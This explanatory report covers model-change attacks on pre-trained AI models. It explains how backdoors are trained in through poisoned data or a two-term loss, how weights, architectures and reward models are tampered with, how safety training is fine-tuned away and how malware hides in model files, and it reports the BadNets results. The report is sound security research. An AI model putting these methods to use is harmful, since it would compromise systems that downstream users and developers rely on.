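# Model-change attacks on pre-trained AI models: how they work and who can carry them out

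## What a pre-trained model consists of and who handles it

A pre-trained model is an AI model that one party has trained on a large, general dataset so that others can use it as it is or adapt it to their own task. Examples include the language models GPT-3 and Llama, and many programs that recognise objects in photographs. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Most organisations therefore build on a model that somebody else made.

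Anyone who handles the model on its way to the user may be able to tamper with it. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "model-change attack" for an attack that alters the model itself, such as its weights or architecture, instead of only the inputs that people send to it. What an attacker can alter depends on what the model contains and whose computers it is on at each stage.

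### Input, architecture and weights

A trained model is a mathematical function:

f(x; A, θ)

Here x is the input, A is the architecture (the layers and operations that turn an input into an output), and θ is the weights, the numbers set by training. The architecture and weights ordinarily stay the same from one input to the next.

A toy spam filter shows how input, architecture and weights each affect the output. Its input is x₁, the number of links in an email, and x₂, the number of earlier emails from the same sender. Its architecture is the rule that it outputs "spam" if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Its weights are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −1. An email with two links from a sender who has written once before scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the filter outputs "spam". If someone lowers w₁ to 0.5, the same email scores −1 and gets through. It also gets through if someone keeps the original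 weights but adds a step to the architecture that caps x₁ at 1, since the score is then 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The sender can also get a score of 0 by deleting a link, which changes only the input.

Real models stack many layers of this kind. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of tampered neural networks, write a layer as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's own learned numbers, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. In a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The network that Gu and colleagues used to read handwritten digits has four layers with learned numbers, and their sizes work out at about 281,000 weights in all. GPT-3 has 175 billion.

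Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The developer collects training data, which for a classifier means inputs x with their correct labels z, and picks a loss function L that measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label. Training then searches for the weights that make the total loss small:

θ* = arg min over θ of Σ L(f(x; A, θ), z)

Developers cannot find an exact solution for large networks, so they approximate one through a long series of small adjustments. They choose the hyperparameters beforehand, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment). The training strategy is the broader plan, such as training first on general text and then on human ratings of the model's answers.

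Gu and colleagues count the number and size of the layers among the hyperparameters, while Yang and colleagues list structure and hyperparameters separately. Separating them is more useful for discussing tampering, because a person who holds a finished model can still add a layer to it, but changing the learning rate has no effect once training is over. Training data, learning rate and training strategy affected θ during training, but they do not appear in f(x; A, θ), and a person can run the model without knowing any of them.

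### Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference

Yang and colleagues divide the life of a pre-trained model into three stages. The first is pre-training, in which the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them on a very large dataset. This takes weeks or months and, for the largest models, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips and others rent them, so the weights may be on another company's machines from the beginning. Gu and colleagues examine a case of greater dependence, in which a customer sends a cloud trainer a description of the network and receives finished weights. The customer chooses the architecture but must rely on the trainer's account of how the weights were produced.

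Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a smaller dataset, such as radiological images or legal drafts. Full fine-tuning updates every layer. Partial fine-tuning freezes most of the weights and becomes the practical choice as models grow. One popular technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that an adapter works only with the exact version of the model it was trained for, and that the behaviour with any other version is undefined.

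Developers also make new models from existing ones without ordinary fine-tuning. In merging, they combine the weights of several trained models, for instance by taking a weighted average, without further training. In distillation, they train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A merged model inherits from all of its sources, so a company that downloads it may depend on developers it has never dealt with.

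Inference is the use of the model to turn an input into an output, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. By this stage the model is usually one component of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Such a system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. The filter is not part of f(x; A, θ), so a person who copies the weights to another computer does not get the filter with them.

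### The parties along the way

| Party | When it handles the model | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pre-training, and often the first fine-tuning | Architecture, weights, training data and settings |
| Cloud trainer | Training on a customer's behalf | The customer's data and network description, and the weights it produces |
| Model hub | Between one party's training and the next party's use | Copies of weights and related files, for others to download |
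| Downstream developer | Fine-tuning and integration into a product | A downloaded copy, or a right to order fine-tuning from a host |
| Host | Inference | The weights on its servers and the software around them |
| End user | Inference | Inputs and outputs only, unless the user runs a downloaded copy |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and hosts GPT-5, and a firm that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and publishes the result is a downstream developer of the original model and a supplier of the new one. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode et al., 2026) reduces the roles to "producers", who create, train or publish models, and "consumers", who reuse them in applications.

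Model hubs were small when researchers first worried about them. Gu and colleagues counted 39 models in the Caffe Model Zoo, which in 2017 was the most popular repository of pre-trained models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that the hub Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and that its users included more than 200,000 companies. He also announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy it. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* gave the expected completion date as the first half of 2027.

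A model downloaded from a hub can include code as well as numbers. Software has to carry out the operations of the model's architecture, and for common architectures the user already has that software in a standard library. Some models depend on custom code instead, so the user receives part of the architecture as a program written by a stranger. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites an analysis of two million Hugging Face models by Laufer and colleagues, who found over 4,000 distinct architectures and a growing share of models that depend on custom code.

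### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Definitions differ on what else must be available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into numbered pieces), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) requires only that the weights be downloadable, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data and training code are released.

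In practice, developers often release a model without its training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, but its documentation describes the training data only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a much fuller release, in which the developers published the weights, training code and evaluation code, and used only public datasets. Yang and colleagues call Llama "open-source", but Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to Llama and has not published its training code, so many people would reserve the word for releases closer to that of Apertus.

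A hosted model runs on its owner's servers. The user sends inputs and receives outputs through a website or a programming interface, and may not know how many models and filters process them. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers change a model's weights without ever holding them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a customer supplies data and the provider retrains the model, keeps the resulting weights on its own infrastructure and charges for each use.

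The two kinds of release also differ in what can be done about a flaw discovered later. A host can repair the model for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A hub can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep theirs.

Security researchers describe the same differences as degrees of access. White-box access means full knowledge of a model's structure, hyperparameters, weights, training strategy and training data. A party with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ordinary customers of cloud-hosted models have this kind of access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model without its training data has a level of access between the two.

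### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a word in a sentence or a sticker on a road sign. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists three ways a backdoor can enter a model: poisoned training data, malicious code and direct alteration of the weights.

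*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) sets out the attacker's two aims formally. Let τ(x) be the input x with the trigger added, y the correct label, yₜ the label that the attacker wants, and θ′ the weights of the tampered model. The attacker looks for weights such that, for as many inputs as possible,

f(x; A, θ′) = y and f(τ(x); A, θ′) = yₜ

Each aim has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. For a classifier, researchers should count only triggered inputs whose true label differs from the target label yₜ, as *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) does. Otherwise, the rate would include correct answers, such as "speed limit" for a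 speed-limit sign with a sticker on it.

Suppose a company buys a model that recognises road signs, and the attacker's label is "speed limit". The model is right on 97 of 100 clean photographs, so its clean accuracy is 97%. It outputs "speed limit" for 95 of 100 photographs of other signs with the trigger sticker, so the attack success rate is 95%. The buyer doesn't know about the sticker and tests the model only on clean photographs, so the model passes if the buyer requires 95% accuracy. Gu and colleagues assume this check, in which the user accepts the model if its accuracy on held-back data reaches a target.

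The score of 97% depends only on the model's outputs for those 100 clean photographs. An unaltered model with the same outputs would have the same score, however differently it treated a sign with a sticker. Testing 10,000 clean photographs would give a more exact estimate of clean accuracy but no information about triggered inputs. Even if the buyer's 100 photographs had included one with the sticker, it would have lowered the score by at most 1 percentage point, which is less than the score's standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or about 1.7 percentage points. A test on the triggered photographs would reveal the attack, because the model would get at most 5 in 100 right, but the buyer would have to know the trigger to run it.

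The figures in this example are close to what Gu and colleagues measured. They built 90 tampered versions of their digit reader, each of which misread one digit as another when a small mark appeared in the image. On clean images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the untampered network's, and sometimes it was slightly lower. On marked images, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

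Gu and colleagues also tampered with three road-sign networks, each with a different sticker as its trigger. The networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, and Gu and colleagues concluded that all three would pass validation. That is true if validation checks only average accuracy, but the network with 87.1% average accuracy scored 76.3% on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. A buyer could have noticed this drop by comparing each class against an honestly trained network, but a buyer who outsourced training to save money is unlikely to have one.

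## The definition of a model-change attack and the access it assumes

Gu and colleagues studied an attacker who trained the customer's network from start to finish and could change anything in it. Other attackers have far less control. A person who downloads an open-weight model can alter that copy but had no influence on its original training, and a person who puts false text on a website can only hope that a developer collects it as training data. Yang and colleagues count all of these people as model-change attackers, yet they describe every attacker in the category as having full access to the model.

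### Three categories of attack

Yang and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker changes. Model-change attacks consist of "altering the target pre-trained models themselves, such as their architecture and weights". In an input-change attack, the attacker alters what the model receives, for instance by wording a harmful request so that a chatbot answers it despite its safety training. In a no-change attack, the attacker only observes how the model responds. One example is model extraction, in which the attacker collects a model's answers to many queries and trains an imitation on them. Another is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data.

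In the toy spam filter from the previous section, deleting a link is an input-change attack, while lowering w₁ or capping the link count is a model-change attack. Sending the filter hundreds of ordinary emails and working out the weights from its classifications is a no-change attack.

Model-change attacks can take place during pre-training, fine-tuning or inference, whereas no-change and input-change attacks take place only at inference. The model-change attacker is either a service provider or a malicious user, and wants to make a publicly available model behave in a way they choose. The goal may be specific, such as labelling every sign that has a sticker on it as "speed limit", or it may be just to make the model give wrong answers. Some attackers preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs so that nobody notices the change, while others try to ruin that accuracy.

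The survey divides the methods into three strategies. A poison-based attacker plants harmful examples in data that a developer will use for training, and may never learn whether the developer used those examples. A training-based attacker runs the training and adds a goal to the loss function, such as giving the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. An edit-based attacker changes the finished model without training it. Of the 17 entries in Yang and colleagues' summary table, six are poison-based, nine are training-based and two are edit-based.

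They define the edit-based strategy as modifying a model's structure or hyperparameters, but one of the two edit-based entries is Li and colleagues' method of editing a subset of the weights. The other covers two studies in which researchers changed text-generation settings, which they count as hyperparameters, or removed an instruction placed before the user's message. None of the 17 entries involves changing the architecture, although the definition of a model-change attack lists architecture first. Such attacks do exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes "architectural backdoors", in which the attacker changes a model's structure so that it misbehaves when a trigger appears.

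### Reading and writing each part of the model

Yang and colleagues use "white-box access" in two senses. When they discuss what attackers know, it means full information about the model and its training. When they discuss what attackers can do, it covers the ability to modify the training strategy, training data, structure, hyperparameters, weights and input. An attacker can have one kind of access without the other. Someone who obtains a leaked copy of a closed model's weights can study them but can't alter the copy on the company's servers, while a customer of a fine-tuning service can alter weights without seeing them.

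An attacker who knows a model's structure, or architecture, can build a similar model and practise the attack on it. Yang and colleagues note that open and closed language models share the same basic design, the transformer, so an attack that works on one may also work on another. An attacker who can change the structure can alter the target model directly. MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists removing layers, adding operations before or after the existing ones, and inserting a second network that changes the model's behaviour for certain inputs. An attacker can also add useless operations so that the model needs more computation to run.

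A person who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model in private and calculate its gradients. A gradient measures how much an output changes when one number changes slightly. In the spam filter, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

so its gradient with respect to the number of links, x₁, is w₁, and its gradient with respect to w₁ is x₁. Both equal 2 for the email in the earlier example. Deleting one link therefore lowers the score by 2, and lowering w₁ by 1.5 lowers the score by 3. A spammer who can read the weights but not write to them can use the gradient with respect to the input to decide what to delete. Only someone with write access can make use of the gradient with respect to the weights.

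Knowledge of the weights is therefore just as useful for input-change attacks. Yang and colleagues state that input-change attackers have no access to the model's internals, but they also describe a "gradient-based" group of input-change attacks that requires white-box access. A model-change attack differs in that the attacker writes to the weights. This can in principle give the model any behaviour its architecture allows, but only in the copy the attacker controls. The change affects nobody else until other people run that copy or receive its output.

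Hyperparameters matter mainly during training. A poisoner who knows the batch size and the number of passes through the data can estimate how often the planted examples will appear during training. Someone who can change the settings of the training run can do damage without touching the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network at each training step. By manipulating which parts were switched off, the attacker lowered the model's accuracy on chosen classes.

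Knowing the training strategy helps an attacker place a backdoor where later training won't alter it, such as in layers the user plans to freeze. An attacker who can change the strategy can choose what the model learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Shi and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, put a backdoor in the reward model. Any language model that a developer then trained with that reward model would learn the behaviour the attacker chose, even though the attacker never changed the language model's weights directly.

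An attacker who can read the training data can choose triggers that suit the task. Some backdoor methods depend on this, but Chen and colleagues found a way to insert a backdoor without detailed knowledge of the task the model would later perform. An attacker who can write to the data can add, remove or alter examples, but might not control their labels. In a "clean-label" attack, every planted example is correctly labelled. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks typically need more planted examples, but they consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker doesn't control the labels.

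The last item is the input, which must contain the trigger before a backdoor does anything. In many studies the attacker adds the trigger, but ordinary users can activate the backdoor themselves if the trigger is a phrase they type anyway, such as a product name. A user who has stripped the safety training from a model needs no trigger and can make harmful requests in plain words.

### What the attacks need in practice

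The following table compares the access that Yang and colleagues assign to each main type of attack with what the attacker needs to carry it out.

| Attack | Access in Yang and colleagues | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning data that others collect | Mostly black-box | Where the developer is likely to find data | A small part of that data |
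| Training a backdoor into a model | White-box | Enough to run the training | The weights, through training on the attacker's own data |
| Poisoning a reward model | White-box | What kind of answers the reward model will score | The reward model, but not the weights of the model it guides |
| Editing chosen weights | White-box | Architecture and weights | A subset of the weights |
| Altering the architecture | White-box, without an example | How the model's program works | The program or the file that describes the architecture |
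| Fine-tuning away safety training | White-box | The weights, or only how to use a host's fine-tuning service | The weights, directly or through the host |
| Changing decoding settings | White-box | What the settings do | The settings for the attacker's own requests |

None of these attacks requires everything in the definition of white-box access. The clearest example is the original pre-training data. An attacker who starts from a published model supplies new data for the tampering and doesn't need the trillions of words the developer first trained it on. Releasing the weights without the training data therefore doesn't prevent most of these attacks.

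An attacker may also have more access than the attack requires. A cloud trainer knows the architecture, weights and training data of a customer's model, but could poison the data without using the weights. Researchers usually assume full access because it is convenient, and only some also test the attack with less. The access they assume is therefore a poor guide to the minimum an attacker would need.

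### Contradictions in the definition

Five of the 17 attacks in the table by Yang and colleagues, all of them poisoning attacks, assume black-box access, even though the definition assigns white-box access to the whole category. This contradiction matters more than the others because it affects who can carry out a model-change attack. A company that took the definition literally might believe it could keep out every such attacker by protecting its weights and training code, while still collecting training data from websites that anyone can edit.

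The treatment of system prompts is inconsistent in a different way. A system prompt is text that the operator of a chatbot puts ahead of each user's message. Yang and colleagues count the removal of a system prompt as a model change. They also review a study in which researchers rewrote the system prompt so that the model would play an expert in ciphers, and they count this as an input change. Yet both acts alter the same thing. If s is the system prompt and x is the user's message, the model computes

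f(s, x; A, θ)

and a person who rewrites or deletes s leaves the architecture A and the weights θ as they were.

Decoding settings also lie outside A and θ. They govern how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. The best-known setting, temperature, controls how random the choice is, and changing it does not change the weights. Part of the confusion may arise because Yang and colleagues use "parameters" both for the weights and for settings like temperature. They write that attackers "modify model parameter directly" at inference, but the two studies they cite are about decoding settings and system prompts.

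This also explains why Yang and colleagues list GPT-3 as closed-source but include it among the white-box victims of model-change attacks. The entry seems to refer to work by Perez and colleagues, who altered GPT-3's responses by adjusting temperature and a related setting. The survey also cites this work under input-change attacks, where it lists GPT-3 as a black-box victim. The black-box label is better, since neither kind of experiment requires seeing or altering GPT-3's weights.

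The description of service providers matters more, because it affects how users can check a model. Yang and colleagues describe providers in one place as parties "who train and publish clean models" and elsewhere as attackers. "Clean" may mean only that the model looks clean to its users, or the provider may publish a clean model and tamper with a later version. Users can compare a suspect copy with the original if an attacker altered a clean model after its release, but there is no clean original if the provider tampered with the model during pre-training.

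In one of the attacks in the survey, Carlini and colleagues trained a poisoned version of the image-text matching model CLIP from scratch. Yang and colleagues class this as a model-change attack, although there was no earlier version to change. "Altering" a model must therefore include making it different from the model that honest training would have produced.

A model-change attack is one in which an attacker makes a model's architecture or weights differ from those that the developer published or that honest training would have produced. The attacker may change them directly, by editing a file, or indirectly, through the training data, the reward model, the training code or a fine-tuning service. This definition is consistent because it depends only on what the attacker changes, and treats what the attacker knows separately. Knowledge makes an attack more precise and more likely to succeed,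 but an attacker who changes the weights without it has still carried out a model-change attack.

On this reading, an outsider who poisons a model's training data has carried out a model-change attack, but a customer who raises the temperature for a single request has not. Altering a model's default decoding settings is a borderline case. Developers usually publish these settings with the model, so someone who alters them affects everyone who downloads it. The weights stay the same, but the alteration reaches users in the same way as a change to the weights would. It makes sense to study such alterations together with model changes, though comparing the weights will not reveal them.

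### Poisoning by outsiders

An outsider who poisons training data has the least access of any model-change attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe one method. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the material from those addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content. Developers who download the dataset afterwards receive the attacker's material, even though the attacker has never seen the model, the training code or the rest of the data. The publisher can prevent this by listing each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Developers then reject any file whose hash doesn't match.

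A hash protects only against changes made after the publisher calculated it, so it would not help if the attacker's material was already on the site when the publisher compiled the list.

Opinions differ on how much an outsider can achieve with a tiny share of the data. Yang and colleagues write that the effect of such a small amount is unknown, but they report in their section on defences that poisoning 75 of 3 million image-text training pairs (0.0025%) can compromise a model like CLIP. Vassilev and colleagues also cite evidence that a relatively small portion of a dataset can be enough.

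The CLIP result is harder to apply to the largest language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. If an attacker had to poison the same share as in the CLIP example, that would mean 275 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed. If an attacker instead needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset gives the developer no extra protection. The CLIP result alone can't show which is true, because it gives one number of poisoned examples for one size of dataset.

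Outsiders have poisoned real systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Attackers also sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused the security service VirusTotal to misclassify it. All three systems updated themselves continuously from public input, so the attackers could see the results and try again. By contrast, a person who plants text for a language model may wait months for the next training run and then be unable to tell whether the developer included the text.

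This uncertainty makes poisoning an unusual kind of model-change attack. The model changes only if a developer unknowingly trains on the planted examples, and a good filter may prevent that. By contrast, an attacker with access to the weights can run the altered model and measure the attack success rate before anyone else receives it.

Some attacks called "poisoning" leave the model unchanged. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) includes one on systems that look up documents in a database before answering. An attacker who adds a false document can make such a system give the wrong name for a company's chief executive. The model's weights stay the same, and deleting the document restores the correct answer. This report classes this as an input-change attack because the document reaches the model as part of its input.

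Xu and Parhi nevertheless discuss it under attacks on the training phase. They use "input-based" for attacks that modify the training dataset, which Yang and colleagues call model-change attacks, and this difference can confuse readers of both surveys. They also write that these attackers need full access to the training data and influence over the training process. That describes an attacker inside the developer's organisation, but not the buyer of a web domain, who has neither.

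### Fine-tuning and frozen weights

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why pre-trained models are a special case. First, pre-training is so expensive that attackers concentrate on fine-tuning, whereas attacks on traditional models usually target the model's initial training. Second, users of pre-trained models leave the weights frozen. Users of traditional models might retrain them, which weakens an attack.

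The published research leans towards fine-tuning. In the table by Yang and colleagues, 11 of the 17 entries concern fine-tuning alone, four concern either pre-training or fine-tuning, and only one concerns pre-training alone. But these entries are academic work, and academics also cannot afford to pre-train a large model, so the pattern may reflect their budgets as much as attackers' preferences. A malicious provider that is already paying for pre-training could tamper with the model at that stage at little extra cost.

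Model-change attacks were already possible on traditional models, so the contrast with large models is weaker than it seems. Vassilev and colleagues describe TrojNN, an attack on ordinary neural networks in which the attacker starts with a finished network, uses it to work out a suitable trigger, and then retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger. This is much the same as downloading a pre-trained model and fine-tuning a backdoor into it. Large models have made this kind of attack more attractive because more people now build on finished models.

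The argument about frozen weights is partly right, because many users run a model exactly as they received it and others train only a small component on top. Jia and colleagues, whom Yang and colleagues cite, put a backdoor in a pre-trained image model, and new classifiers built on it inherited the backdoor. But the survey also describes users who update every layer. For them, the danger depends on how well the alteration survives further training, which some backdoors do.

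The two arguments fit together only for one type of attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes a published model and passes the altered copy to people who use it unchanged. If a company instead fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned examples, the company's own training installs the attack, so leaving the weights frozen would have prevented it. If a malicious user fine-tunes a model to remove its safety training, the user intends the change and has no reason to reverse it. The term "fine-tuning stage" covers all three cases, although each involves a different party doing the fine-tuning and a different party being harmed.

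### Closed models

Yang and colleagues conclude that model-change attacks can't reach closed models. Their stated reason, that "attacking these commercial models is more valuable", may explain why the limitation would matter to an attacker, but it doesn't explain why the limitation exists. In their closing discussion, they predict that edit-based attacks will not become common because models such as GPT-4 don't let users modify settings like temperature.

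A customer of a closed model may be able to set its temperature. *SecInfer* (2025), a study of defences against malicious instructions in a model's input, used the closed models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. Following the service's documentation, it set the temperature to 0.7 and the maximum answer length to 500 tokens. Such settings give a customer little power over the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues treat temperature as part of query access, the ability to send requests and receive answers, which they distinguish from "model control", the ability to modify weights.

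They also say that an outsider may obtain model control through openly available weights or a public fine-tuning service. The general claim about closed models is too strong, because customers of a fine-tuning service can change the weights of a model they never hold. Poisoning is another route, because developers of closed models also collect text from the web, and a poisoner does not need to know which company will use it.

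A provider can also alter its own closed model, and so can an employee or intruder with the right access to its servers. Yang and colleagues list service providers among the attackers but then discuss closed models as if only users could attack them. Their conclusion holds for ordinary customers, who would have to break into the host's systems before they could edit chosen weights or add a layer.

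### The definitions from MITRE, NIST and RAND

Three organisations outside academia have published descriptions of similar attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, includes *Manipulate AI Model* in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The entry covers attackers who directly manipulate a model to change its behaviour or introduce malicious code, and has three sub-techniques, for the weights, the architecture and malware. *Model Manipulation*, an entry by the American research institute RAND, covers an attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals" a pre-trained model. The nearest equivalent in the NIST taxonomy is "model poisoning", which Vassilev and colleagues describe as an attempt to modify a trained model directly and give it malicious functions.

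| What the attacker does | Yang and colleagues | MITRE | Vassilev and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the weights | Model-change attack | Included | Model poisoning | Included |
| Changes the architecture | Model-change attack | Included | Backdoor poisoning | Included |
| Poisons the training data | Model-change attack | Included as a way to change weights | Data poisoning, a separate class | Not mentioned |
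| Changes decoding settings | Model-change attack | Not mentioned | Query access | "Configuration" included |
| Hides malware in the model's file | Not mentioned | Included | Malicious code from suppliers counts as model poisoning | Tampered packaging included |
| Steals the model | No-change attack, if by querying | Not included | Model extraction, if by querying | Included |

Vassilev and colleagues give the clearest account of access because they list an attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately. The capabilities may include control of the training data, the model, the source code of the training software, or the inputs, as well as query access. For knowledge, they add a "gray-box" level between white-box and black-box, which covers an attacker who has the weights but not the training data.

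Treating an attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately makes it possible to describe attackers who fit neither of the roles in the survey. One example is a dishonest participant in federated learning, where many participants train a model together. Each trains on private data and sends an update to a central server, which combines the updates. A dishonest participant can send a malicious update that inserts a backdoor in the shared model, without seeing anyone else's data. This attacker is neither the provider nor an ordinary user, and has write access to the model without full knowledge of its training. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have designed most model poisoning attacks for this setting.

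They are less clear about architecture. They discuss architectural backdoors under data-related backdoor attacks, although an attacker can change a model's structure without poisoning any data. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers changes to the weights, whether the attacker edits them directly, fine-tunes the model, trains it on poisoned data or interferes with training in some other way. MITRE lists changes to the architecture in a separate entry. This separation is useful because someone who checks only the weights could miss an added layer that has no learned weights.

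The malware entry covers more than changes to the model's behaviour. According to MITRE's *Embed Malware*, a model's file may contain instructions as well as weights. A common example is pickle, a format for saving Python data. When a user opens a pickle file, the computer may run commands hidden in it, so an attacker can steal files or take control of the machine before the model processes any input.

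MITRE adds that a model with embedded malware may still work as expected. In that case f(x; A, θ) is the same function as before, with the same clean accuracy and no trigger, so none of the measures for backdoors would reveal the malware. Copying only the weights into a new file would remove the malware but not a backdoor in the weights. Malware that leaves the architecture and weights alone is therefore better understood as an attack on the user's computer, delivered through the model's file. It also becomes a model-change attack if the hidden code later alters the weights or the model's operations.

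RAND extends the category to the "execution environment", meaning the software and machines that run the model. An attacker there could swap in another model at loading or alter the model's answers before they reach the user. The user would see the same result as from a tampered model, but inspecting the stored file would not reveal the attack. RAND also lists ways an attacker can get access, including stolen passwords, poorly isolated systems, compromised suppliers and insiders. An insider at a model developer has the provider's access without the provider's consent. The survey's two roles cover neither this insider nor an intruder with a stolen password.

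Including theft is harder to justify. Copying a model's weights does not change the original, so its users receive the same answers as before. Theft still matters as preparation for other attacks, because the thief can calculate gradients and fine-tune the stolen copy to remove its safety training. That fine-tuning is a model-change attack, and the developer cannot inspect or repair the stolen copy.

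## Changing the weights by further training

An attacker who has a model's weights can change them by training, the same method the developer used to set them. This takes data and computing power, but the attacker doesn't need to know what any single weight does, whereas someone who edits weights without training must first find the right ones. The attacker only has to add a second objective to the training, which then searches for weights that meet both objectives.

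### A loss function with two terms

An attacker who wants a backdoor adds a second term to the developer's loss function, measured on examples that contain the trigger:

θ′ = arg min over θ of [ mean L(f(x; A, θ), y) + λ × mean L(f(τ(x); A, θ), yₜ) ]

As before, τ(x) is the input with the trigger added, and yₜ is the attacker's label. The number λ sets how much the triggered examples count.

The clean term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs. Without it, the model could reach almost zero loss by outputting yₜ for every input, and the buyer's first test would expose the attack. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, kept clean examples in their poisoned data for this reason. The trigger term raises the attack success rate. If λ is close to zero, the model may not learn to respond to the trigger, and if λ is very large, the model will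 lose clean accuracy wherever the two aims conflict.

An attacker can get the same effect without writing a new loss function. Suppose a dataset has N ordinary examples, and the attacker adds ρN triggered copies with the label yₜ. The ordinary total loss is then

N × (mean clean loss + ρ × mean triggered loss)

so adding the copies is equivalent to setting λ = ρ. Gu and colleagues built their tampered networks in this way. As they increased the share of triggered images, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. The equation also explains how an outsider who can only plant data can create the same kind of backdoor as someone who runs the training, although the outsider has to make do with a much smaller ρ.

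It isn't obvious that one network can meet both aims. Gu and colleagues first imagined adding a separate network to recognise the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer whenever the trigger is present. A cloud trainer can't add these if the customer has specified the architecture, so training has to find weights that make the customer's own network do both jobs.

### The BadNets experiments

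In addition to the 90 attacks that each changed one digit into another, Gu and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to read every marked digit as the next one up. It did so on all but 0.56% of marked images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the unattacked network's 0.50%.

Gu and colleagues trained their road-sign networks on 8,612 photographs of American signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They trained one network to give any wrong answer when an image contained a yellow square the size of a sticky note. It classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly, compared with 82.0% for an untampered network on the same images. On clean signs, the tampered network scored 86.4% and the untampered one 90.0%, a larger gap than with digits. They also stuck a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it.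 A network with the yellow-square backdoor labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that the trigger can work on a real sign as well as in an edited image.

They then tested whether a backdoor would survive when a user adapted the American network to Swedish signs, which their dataset divides into five classes. The user kept the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and patches of colour, and trained the final three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks.

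| Starting point for the Swedish network | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Tampered American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Tampered network with amplified trigger neurons | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the tampered network's by 13.3, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the tampered network's drop. The backdoor was much weaker than in the tampered American network, which had misclassified almost every triggered sign. The attacker also could no longer control which wrong label the network gave.

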